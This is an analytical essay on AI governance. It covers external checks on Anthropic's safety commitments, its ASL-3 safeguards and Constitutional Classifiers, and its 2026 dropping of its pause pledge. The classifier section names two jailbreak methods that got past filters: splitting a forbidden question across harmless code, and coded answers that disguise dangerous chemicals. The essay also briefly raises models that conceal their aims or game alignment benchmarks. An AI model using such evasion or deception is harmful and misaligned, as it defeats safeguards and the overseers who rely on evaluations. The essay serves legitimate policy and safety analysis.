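In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they evaluate.

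Six METR employees have company equipment and desks at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories. The French headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), which states that the company won't be able to silence them, is therefore only partly right, because Anthropic can withhold some of the evidence for their conclusions.

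METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the difference three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

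Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it contained confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than no disclosure, but if a halt depended on evidence like this, outsiders would have to take METR's word for whether the trigger had occurred.

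Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, a month before Anthropic announced the terms. His main objections are that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

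He is right that the evaluators lack authority. They have no vote on a launch, and if Anthropic rejected their advice, they could only publish. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change its practices, but even they can be slow. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. Still, Anthropic would find it embarrassing to expel METR, particularly after a critical report. And people who work in the building are much more likely than a regulator in Sacramento or Brussels to notice that a company has skipped a test.

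They may not be able to tell whether the test was any good. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, raised a related problem at a conference that EconoTimes covered, which is that evaluators who test a model without the software that turns it into an agent may miss much of what it can do. At Larkfield, then, embedded evaluators could confirm that the outside experts worked for 200 hours, but could do much less about a model that conceals its aims.

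### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that asks for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

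The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything.

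None of this is a commitment to halt. The accord asks companies to fix the problems that auditors find, but doesn't require them to hold a model back in the meantime, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

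The fourth layer could still matter. If an auditor who doesn't work for the chief executive reports directly to a committee of directors, the directors may hear of a problem before the executives have decided what to do about it. How much this helps will depend on whom the companies hire and whether the auditor sees a model before its launch.

### Shareholders and securities law

A listed company can't legally lie to investors about anything important to them. If Larkfield told shareholders that it halted at three break-ins, then secretly carried on after four, and the share price fell when the truth came out, the shareholders could sue. Buyers who rely on false statements in a prospectus don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

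This law protects investors from deception but doesn't protect the public from dangerous models. A company may stay silent about much of what happens inside it, as long as its silence doesn't make its earlier statements misleading. It may also openly weaken its safety policy. American courts often dismiss suits over vague assurances, such as a commitment to the highest standards, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. As with SB 53, a company takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise than a vague one.

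Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee a vital risk. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, investors accused the board of having no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety. A Delaware court let the case go ahead in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. A case like that gives directors a strong reason to set up a safety committee and read its reports, but less reason to order a halt, because courts rarely second-guess a board that considered the evidence and made a bad decision.

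Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the company's public purpose. A shareholder would therefore struggle to sue them for halting a profitable model. Now that the company is listed, anyone with about $2 million of its shares can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose. But the law gives an informed and disinterested board wide protection against that claim too.

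The everyday pressure comes through the share price and mostly favours launching. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who paid for that growth will want to know why the next model is late. A few large ones might worry more about a catastrophe, since it could also wipe out their other investments, but they could demand a halt only if they knew one was due.

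### A government power to block

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed legislation built on five principles, including compulsory embedded evaluators and a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Lifland quotes the passage most important for halts, where Amodei says government should be able to block both commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. These decisions would follow a well-defined administrative process to prevent them from being arbitrary or secretive.

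This would address the weakness described at the start of this section, because a company can't amend a statute. It would also remove much of the excuse for competitor exit clauses, at least among American companies, since the same rule would bind them all. Larkfield's staff could expect people with no shares in the company, as well as their own board, to decide whether to enforce a halt.

Amodei would also let states go further in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but thinks liability, though vital, isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a catastrophe costs ten times its value or a thousand times.

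The most serious objection is that officials wouldn't know when to use the power. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He supports the power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest. That seems right, but it would then matter a great deal who had the burden of proof. A drug company in the United States must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so unclear evidence keeps the medicine off the market. Amodei's wording suggests that an AI company could proceed unless government found the risk unacceptable, which would allow a launch when the evidence was unclear.

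Officials could also abuse the power, for instance by holding up a company that had offended the president. Or they could leave it unused, as an administration that wants AI companies to police themselves might well do. Staff might then be worse off than before, since an executive could answer every objection by saying that the government hadn't blocked the model.

Others distrust the source of the idea. Karpf, writing about Amodei's September essay, welcomed regulation but asked why anyone should let the industry police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. An established company can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a newcomer, so it may gain from rules it sincerely supports. That is a reason for legislators to write the details themselves rather than go without rules.

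Lifland and his colleagues also think a domestic law would not be enough. They expect that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

### Which ties do most for p?

In Larkfield's worked example, safety work is worth more to staff than seeking a softer rule only if they put the probability that a halt will be enforced, p, above 0.3. A government power to block pretraining could raise p the most, because no other outside constraint discussed here could stop pretraining against the company's wishes. That power is still a proposal, and p would rise only if staff expected officials to use it.

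European law is the strongest existing outside constraint. The European Commission can reject a weakened safety framework, impose a substantial fine and take a model off the market. This probably makes a company much more likely to keep its word when releasing a model in Europe, but has much less effect on training or internal use.

SB 53 ranks next, and the RAISE Act will follow in January. These laws make a secret breach riskier, especially if the safety team includes a protected whistleblower, but the company can still change its rule and explain later. Embedded evaluators rank slightly lower on their own because Anthropic can end the arrangement. They would be more useful alongside a law because they could supply the evidence that an attorney general lacks.

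A stock market listing could raise or lower p. It discourages a company from misleading investors about a halt, but it also makes a halt more expensive for the people who must order it, and for most companies the second effect is probably larger. The White House Accord adds least for now, because it contains no commitment to halt and no penalty for companies that ignore it. If its auditors start reporting to directors before launches, it could become more useful than the listing and perhaps the state laws.

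## Did Anthropic's commitment change what it built from 2023 to 2025?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code of Practice was in force yet, so no regulator required this. But Anthropic's own policy barred it from releasing a model that needed these safeguards until they were ready. The release is therefore a good case for judging whether a halt commitment changes what people build.

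In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the policy had led it to develop stronger safeguards. The evidence is fairly good for the filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and weaker for the security of the model's weights.

### What the ASL-3 standard required

By 2025 Anthropic had divided ASL-3 into a standard for deploying a model and a standard for protecting its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes both in its appendices. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

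The deployment standard required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" that ability. Anthropic had to map the ways someone might misuse the model, build several layers of defence, and show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help. It also had to fix new weaknesses promptly, decide in advance what monitoring evidence would be acceptable, set rules for trusted customers who needed fewer restrictions, and cover copies of the model on other companies' platforms. But Anthropic deliberately set no pass mark and no number of testing hours like Larkfield's 200, so the company would judge for itself when the safeguards were robust enough.

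Under the security standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state hackers who targeted many organizations at once. The standard did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or the ten or so private groups with resources comparable to a state's. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees to work on security.

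### How Constitutional Classifiers work

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so one forbidden answer helps a novice only a little. A universal jailbreak would give the novice detailed help with all the steps.

Constitutional Classifiers are separate language models that read conversations with Claude and block this kind of help. To train them, Sharma, Tong and colleagues started with a written list of rules called a constitution (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The rules allow the model to explain the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not how to purify restricted ones. A model that hadn't learned to refuse requests then wrote example requests and answers, some allowed by the rules and some not. The researchers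 translated and reworded these examples, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. If a new danger appears, the team can change the rules and generate new examples.

The first version had two classifiers. One checked the user's request and could block it. The other estimated, after every token Claude wrote, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and stopped the answer if the estimate rose too high. Users could still watch an answer appear word by word.

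Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, by the researchers' estimate, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledged that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power. The researchers then built a more practical version, which blocked 95% of automated attacks in testing, while Claude alone blocked 14%. The result against human attackers therefore applies to the prototype, not to the version with tolerable computing demands. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a public contest to break the first generation turned up one universal jailbreak.

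Further testing found two kinds of attack that worked. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through harmless code and ask Claude to reassemble it. Or they could have Claude answer in a private code, calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. To address this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had one classifier read the request and answer together. That worked better but cost 50% more to run. To cut the cost, they added a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes. The probe checks every conversation at almost no extra cost and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to the full classifier. The scores from both then decide whether to block the answer.

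| | First version (early 2025) | Successor (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 4.4% of automated attacks, down from 86% without classifiers | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 human attempts; no universal jailbreak |
| False refusals | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 0.05% of requests refused |
| Extra computing power | 23.7% | About 1% |

The attack figures in the table measure different things, but Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack a version of the older two-classifier design. These attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts on the successor would have found three or four. Finding only one is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because a filter no better than the old one would do this well about 12% of the time if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. The older design's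 refusal rate had already fallen to 0.073% by the time of this comparison, so most of the fall in refusals came before the new design.

The saving in computing power is much clearer. A filter that adds 23.7% to the computing bill gives managers a lasting reason to remove it, but as long as the policy required strong protection, Anthropic could save that money only by finding a cheaper way to provide it.

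### Controls on outgoing data

To make its model weights harder to steal, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. The weights take up so much storage that a strict limit would make copying them slow, giving security staff a better chance of noticing a theft. If, hypothetically, the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 100 days to copy them. In May 2025 the controls were still preliminary, and Anthropic expected to reach limits that strict only over time.

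To set the limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls the controls a "forcing function" for this reason, and reports that the work made the company better at detecting attacks. This forcing function was small in scale and worked without any threat to a launch.

Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice at careful companies. Anyone who needed access to the model weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired after a limited time. Staff computers would run only approved software.

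### Activating ASL-3

The timing fits the idea that the commitment made people prepare early. In May 2024, a year before any model needed ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that the policy was shaping its discussions of project timelines and staffing, and that it planned to expand its research on classifiers. In October 2024, it published a plan for four layers of protection, including classifiers that would check requests and answers in real time. Sharma and colleagues' paper followed in January 2025. These documents are better evidence than later recollections because they were written before the outcome was known.

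After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to have the safeguards ready for its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. That model, Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still hadn't determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold when it activated the safeguards, and it called the step precautionary.

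The decision was less optional than the word "precautionary" suggests. The policy required the higher standard unless Anthropic could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it couldn't show this for Opus 4. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was either low or high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. If the policy had required proof of danger, Opus 4 might have gone without the safeguards for the nine months between its release and February 2026.

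### How the policy moved people

Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, has given the most detailed inside account of how the policy worked. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without a policy very much like this one. He says researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues had already written in a footnote to their paper on the classifiers that they did the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy.

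Deploying the classifiers took people from across the company. Besides the engineering, someone had to make sure that cloud companies selling access to Claude used the same classifiers, and someone had to decide which customers could be exempt. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with several departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky thinks the classifiers would otherwise have been weak, because so many things had to go right.

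Karnofsky also describes a subtler pressure, which came from the safeguards report Anthropic wrote when it activated ASL-3. The report explained to the board and the public why Anthropic believed it met the deployment standard. Karnofsky worked on it and found that gathering the evidence in one place helped the company see where its defences were weakest. Anthropic also promised in the report to keep checking whether its main points still held. Staff could still exempt a customer or change how the classifiers worked, even if that weakened the filter, but when they considered doing so, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change publicly in the next update.

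Karnofsky has reasons to think well of the policy, because it was the main focus of his job and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He also gave this account while defending the decision to drop the pledge to pause, and it helps that defence. If the policy worked mainly through shared goals and public explanation, Anthropic would lose less by giving up the threat of a halt. But he volunteers a good deal that doesn't flatter the company, including that he is unsure whether the filter was worth the effort and that the researchers might have had something better to do.

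### A mixed result on security

Karnofsky credits the policy with a concerted effort to improve security, and thinks it was good that Anthropic's capacity for security work grew. He is less sure about the heavy focus on protecting model weights and controlling outgoing data, because the same people might have done more good by defending against a wider range of threats. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts this sort of problem, since the standard rewarded protecting weights in particular. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could have met one interpretation, which was not very ambitious, but that a more ambitious one was out of reach.

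Anthropic's staffing figures are not evidence that security took up a growing share of the company's effort as ASL-3 approached. In May 2024 Anthropic reported that about 8% of employees worked in areas related to security, and it expected the share to grow. A year later it reported 5.2%, just above the bottom of the range it had set for ASL-3. The figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic may have counted differently the second time, and a smaller share of a larger company can still be more people.

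Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the standard in what it described as a minor revision. The previous version of the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders as well as any working for a state. It defined a sophisticated insider broadly, as any insider who had or could request access to systems that process model weights.

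Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, doubted that the change was minor. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees could get such access, and he thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so he questioned whether a company that wasn't protected against those employees could be well protected against criminals. He also pointed out that staff can judge security fairly easily by asking how they would steal the weights. If the standard no longer covers theft by those staff, they will find it harder to show that the company falls short of it.

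Greenblatt reports that Anthropic gave two reasons: theft contributes little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, and the dangers of a model able to do a junior researcher's job don't depend on theft. The first is reasonable, because a small terrorist group is much more likely to try a jailbreak than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. Greenblatt replied that someone else might steal the model for commercial reasons and that it could then spread widely. He added that a rival or a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

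The new wording was unclear. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later argued about it with an Anthropic employee who thought "insiders" could include staff at the companies whose data centres run Claude. Habryka estimated that this would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. The employee replied that the model's main danger at this level came from individuals and small groups of terrorists, and promised to push for clearer wording.

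The change reduced how much protection Anthropic had to demonstrate, though the two-person approval system still limited engineers' access to the weights. Greenblatt suspected that the security Anthropic had ready didn't meet the old standard, but he listed ways it could have, such as temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had corrected a badly drafted clause or weakened a requirement it was about to miss. Whatever its motives, Anthropic ended up with better security and an easier standard to meet, much as Larkfield, in the worked example, could do the safety work and also seek a softer rule.

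### What would Anthropic have built anyway?

Outsiders can confirm much of what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, criticised the company for dropping an early promise about defining ASL-4, but found that it appeared to be keeping most of its commitments. Anthropic's reasons are much harder for outsiders to find out, because nearly everything known about them comes from its own staff.

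The lack of a pause doesn't show whether Anthropic's commitment changed what it built. Anthropic would have had no need to pause if the threat of a halt led people to finish the safeguards on time, but also if the safeguards were coming anyway or the company adjusted the standard to fit what it had. Anthropic has also said that it could meet ASL-3 at reasonable cost, so its experience shows at most that a commitment can help when the work is affordable.

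Other companies built similar filters, but OpenAI's doesn't show that Anthropic would have built one without its policy, because OpenAI had a commitment too. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's filter, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a second one that uses more compute examines them. OpenAI's own safety framework required safeguards at the High level, and Anthropic thinks its policy encouraged other companies to adopt such frameworks. A comparison Greenblatt made in May 2025 suggests that Anthropic's policy did make a difference. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to be dangerous enough for ASL-3, and had much worse protection. This is one critic's judgment, but he was criticising Anthropic at the time and had no obvious reason to flatter it.

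Comparing two of Anthropic's own models is more informative. On the day it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The company had the same staff, customers and public pressure for both models, so general caution doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic treated them differently because it could rule out that Sonnet 4 had reached the ASL-3 capability threshold, but couldn't do so for Opus 4. This is good evidence that the policy determined which model got the safeguards, but weaker evidence that the safeguards existed because of the policy, since careful people with no policy would also protect the more dangerous model first.

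Each of the other explanations would leave somewhat different traces.

| Other explanation | Why it is plausible | What would separate it from the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded staff | Anthropic publicly discussed two-person approval in July 2023, before it had a policy | Whether equally worrying dangers that the policy didn't cover got as many people and as much computing power |
| Public pressure | Staff worried about having to explain changes in the safeguards report | Whether work sped up after bad publicity, or when a model was nearing the threshold |
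| Customer demand | Business customers often want proof of good security | Whether customers asked for the safeguard, and whether the company kept it when they complained |

Customer demand is a poor explanation for the filter, because hardly any customer would ask for something that blocks some harmless requests and costs money to run. Karnofsky calls it an odd goal for a business. Anthropic had stronger commercial reasons for the security work, because customers want their data kept safe and the company wants to protect its most valuable asset from theft. It would probably have built many of those 100 controls anyway, though perhaps later.

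The influence of safety-minded staff is the hardest explanation to separate from the commitment, because these staff wrote the policy and then carried it out. The policy might have had little effect without them, but they may also have needed it to get enough help from everyone else. Karnofsky's account fits that combination, which is probably the best explanation for the filter. If so, a company with fewer such people couldn't expect the same result from copying Anthropic's policy.

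An evaluator such as METR could answer some of these questions if it had access to Anthropic's internal records. It could read staffing requests and project plans from 2023 to 2025 to see whether managers assigned people to the filter because a launch depended on it. If the requests cited the policy and managers had turned down similar ones before September 2023, that would be strong evidence that the commitment changed what Anthropic built. The evaluator could also check whether Anthropic's security on 13 May 2025 met the standard in force that day.

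Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but its later conduct is limited evidence of whether the pledge had made it maintain its filter. Letting the filter decay would have suggested that it had. However, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The filter was also cheap to run and already in place by then, so keeping it required much less commitment than building it had.

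## Why did Anthropic withdraw its commitment in 2026, and what replaced it?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, a complete rewrite. The company kept its existing safeguards but no longer promised to pause development until it had built the remaining ones.

### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in May 2025, opened with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits this promise. Anthropic now says it aims for the benefits of its models to the world as a whole to outweigh the harms. Under that standard, it could release a model it considered dangerous if it expected the benefits to be greater.

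| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Don't train or deploy | Explain the decision in a Risk Report; delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| A model helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| A model helps well-resourced teams make worse weapons | Probably ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had yet to define | ASL-3 safeguards for a wider set of uses; anything stronger is a recommendation to the industry |
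| A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | At least enough security to stop theft by states | A list of safety projects; security against states is a recommendation to the industry |

Anthropic kept most of its internal procedures, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and the channels for reporting breaches. GovAI noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers without explanation and had added sabotage by AI systems.

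GovAI also points out that Anthropic now starts with looser requirements and will tighten them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it started with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors did less. This change matters for incentives even if the company would make the same decisions under both policies, because staff who used to expect a halt unless the leadership made an exception can now expect to continue unless the leadership decides to stop.

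### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic conceded that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial hadn't settled the question. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

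Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could show the evidence to governments and competitors and ask them to act too. Ambiguous evidence made that hard. This ambiguity explains well why the plan didn't work, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the pledge, because Anthropic had shown with Claude Opus 4 that it could apply stricter safeguards while still unsure whether the model had crossed a threshold.

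Anthropic's second reason was political. The policy's designers expected that by the time models became very dangerous, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards no company could build alone. Instead, Anthropic found that governments had moved slowly and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

The company also doubted that it could meet the later requirements by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. RAND considered SL5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". GovAI equates the next security standard in Anthropic's old policy with SL4, which is less demanding. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the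 policy, saw no way to meet even that standard by then without halting development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Anthropic could have defined the later standards loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The last reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Critics replied that a company's caution depends on what it does, and that it is hard to see how a company is more cautious than its least careful competitor if it moves just as fast. Anthropic could answer that it still spends more on safeguards that don't slow it down. That is a real difference, but it doesn't help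 with a danger when slowing down is the only safeguard available.

Karnofsky considered the old policy badly designed and had been pressing for a replacement since February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 and a year before it announced that it was withdrawing the pledge. He denied that a sudden rise in risk or new disappointment with governments had prompted the change.

### Did unreachable milestones distort risk assessment?

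Karnofsky thinks the old policy's later milestones were so far out of reach that the incentives they created made Anthropic's assessments and plans worse. He expected the company to have to keep arguing either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards met the standard, because admitting otherwise would have had dire consequences. He would not have been excited to write Risk Reports in those conditions.

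The earlier Larkfield example shows why this could happen. Suppose the company's policy required security against state hackers, and that building it would take a year of halted work however early staff began. Preparing early would then avoid no delay, so D would be zero and safety work would be worth nothing to the company as a way of shortening the halt. But a test result just below the threshold would avoid all 52 weeks, worth $10.4 billion. Even if staff put the chance of enforcement at 0.1 and had only an even chance of getting that result, trying for it would be worth $520 million. A distant milestone therefore moves staff effort from building safeguards to disputing the evidence.

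Karnofsky concludes that a good forcing function sets a goal that is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. An unambitious goal changes nothing, and an unachievable one leads to the arguments just described. By "robustly beneficial" he means that the goal should still be worth pursuing if circumstances change, and should be a better use of people's time than the alternatives. For instance, a company might do more good by making a filter fairly hard to beat on many topics than by making it very hard to beat on a few. He thinks the goal for the filter against help with weapons was ambitious and achievable, but he isn't sure it was robustly beneficial. Anthropic's later security goals were not achievable.

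There is a serious objection to the rule of choosing only achievable goals. Anthropic had derived its old milestones from what would keep the risk low, and such milestones may not be achievable. If they aren't, the old policy was meant to halt development, even for years. Achievable goals motivate staff better, but the company may meet all of them while its models remain dangerous. A policy designed to motivate staff was therefore bound to disappoint people who wanted it to restrain development. Karnofsky accepts something like this limitation. He never expected voluntary policies to make the risk very low on their own, and he wants as much risk reduction as possible for a given amount of commercial harm.

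There is little evidence that distortion occurred. The main source is Karnofsky, who was defending the change. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 may also offer some evidence. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of its staff. It reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it. Some had first given answers that suggested otherwise, but Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had misjudged the threshold or were less sure on reflection.

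This survey is a poor way to measure anything that could halt a company's work. It had only sixteen respondents, and they were employees who could probably guess which answer would cause trouble. If a company questions only the people who gave the inconvenient answer, it won't catch mistakes by those who gave the convenient one. But the survey is weak evidence for Karnofsky's claim, because crossing this particular threshold would not have required a years-long halt. Anthropic would mainly have had to write a case that it was controlling the risk, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of that report. The survey seems to be better evidence that Anthropic had run out of good tests than that it was avoiding the result.

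Anthropic's behaviour in May 2025 fits Karnofsky's theory better. It treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous, without proof that it was, at a time when the required filter was ready. A company can more easily admit a danger it knows how to handle. Still, instead of dropping the pledge, Anthropic could have given the decision about thresholds to people who had nothing to lose from a halt.

### Was it ever a promise?

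Habryka, the LessWrong administrator who had argued with Anthropic's staff about the security standard, is one of the policy's most persistent critics. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He had been asking them about what he understood to be an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities. Many of them disputed that promise and said the scaling policy was the explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

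Habryka also recalled a 2023 exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the pause clause, and called the criticism lazy. In 2026, Habryka answered that the policy had never included the most important condition, which was that Anthropic's leaders still had to think a pause was a good idea when the time came. If they didn't, they could change the policy. He compared this to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then amends its privacy policy, as a clause in the policy allows, and sends the messages to strangers.

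Several critics said that people had relied on the pledge, and one thought some had made career decisions because of it. Habryka said that when he told people China would steal the weights of any really powerful American model, they answered that preventing this must be possible, because Anthropic had committed to making itself secure against states. He had thought for years that it wasn't possible, and that Anthropic would weaken the standard before having to meet it. If his account of those conversations is accurate, the pledge affected how people outside the company thought about an arms race with China, as well as how engineers inside it spent their time.

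Hubinger replied that he had been answering a question about what the text said, and hadn't claimed that it would never change. He added that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by becoming regulation, and that people should expect less from them now that this looked very unlikely. The first part of his reply is correct but rather narrow, because someone who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know what it will do, and asks about the text only to find that out.

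Karnofsky conceded more to the critics, saying he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. But he maintained that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals, and that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically. He was also surprised that critics gave so few specific examples of who had promised what, and who had made important plans based on those promises.

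Critics cited Karnofsky's own earlier paper against him. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) had described commitments under which a company would delay AI development or deployment if it needed to, so that its protections would be ready in time. He pointed out that the paper also suggested an exception for when someone outside the scheme was close to building more capable models. Anthropic's policy had contained a clause about competitors from the start, and a broad one since October 2024, so the pledge was never unconditional.

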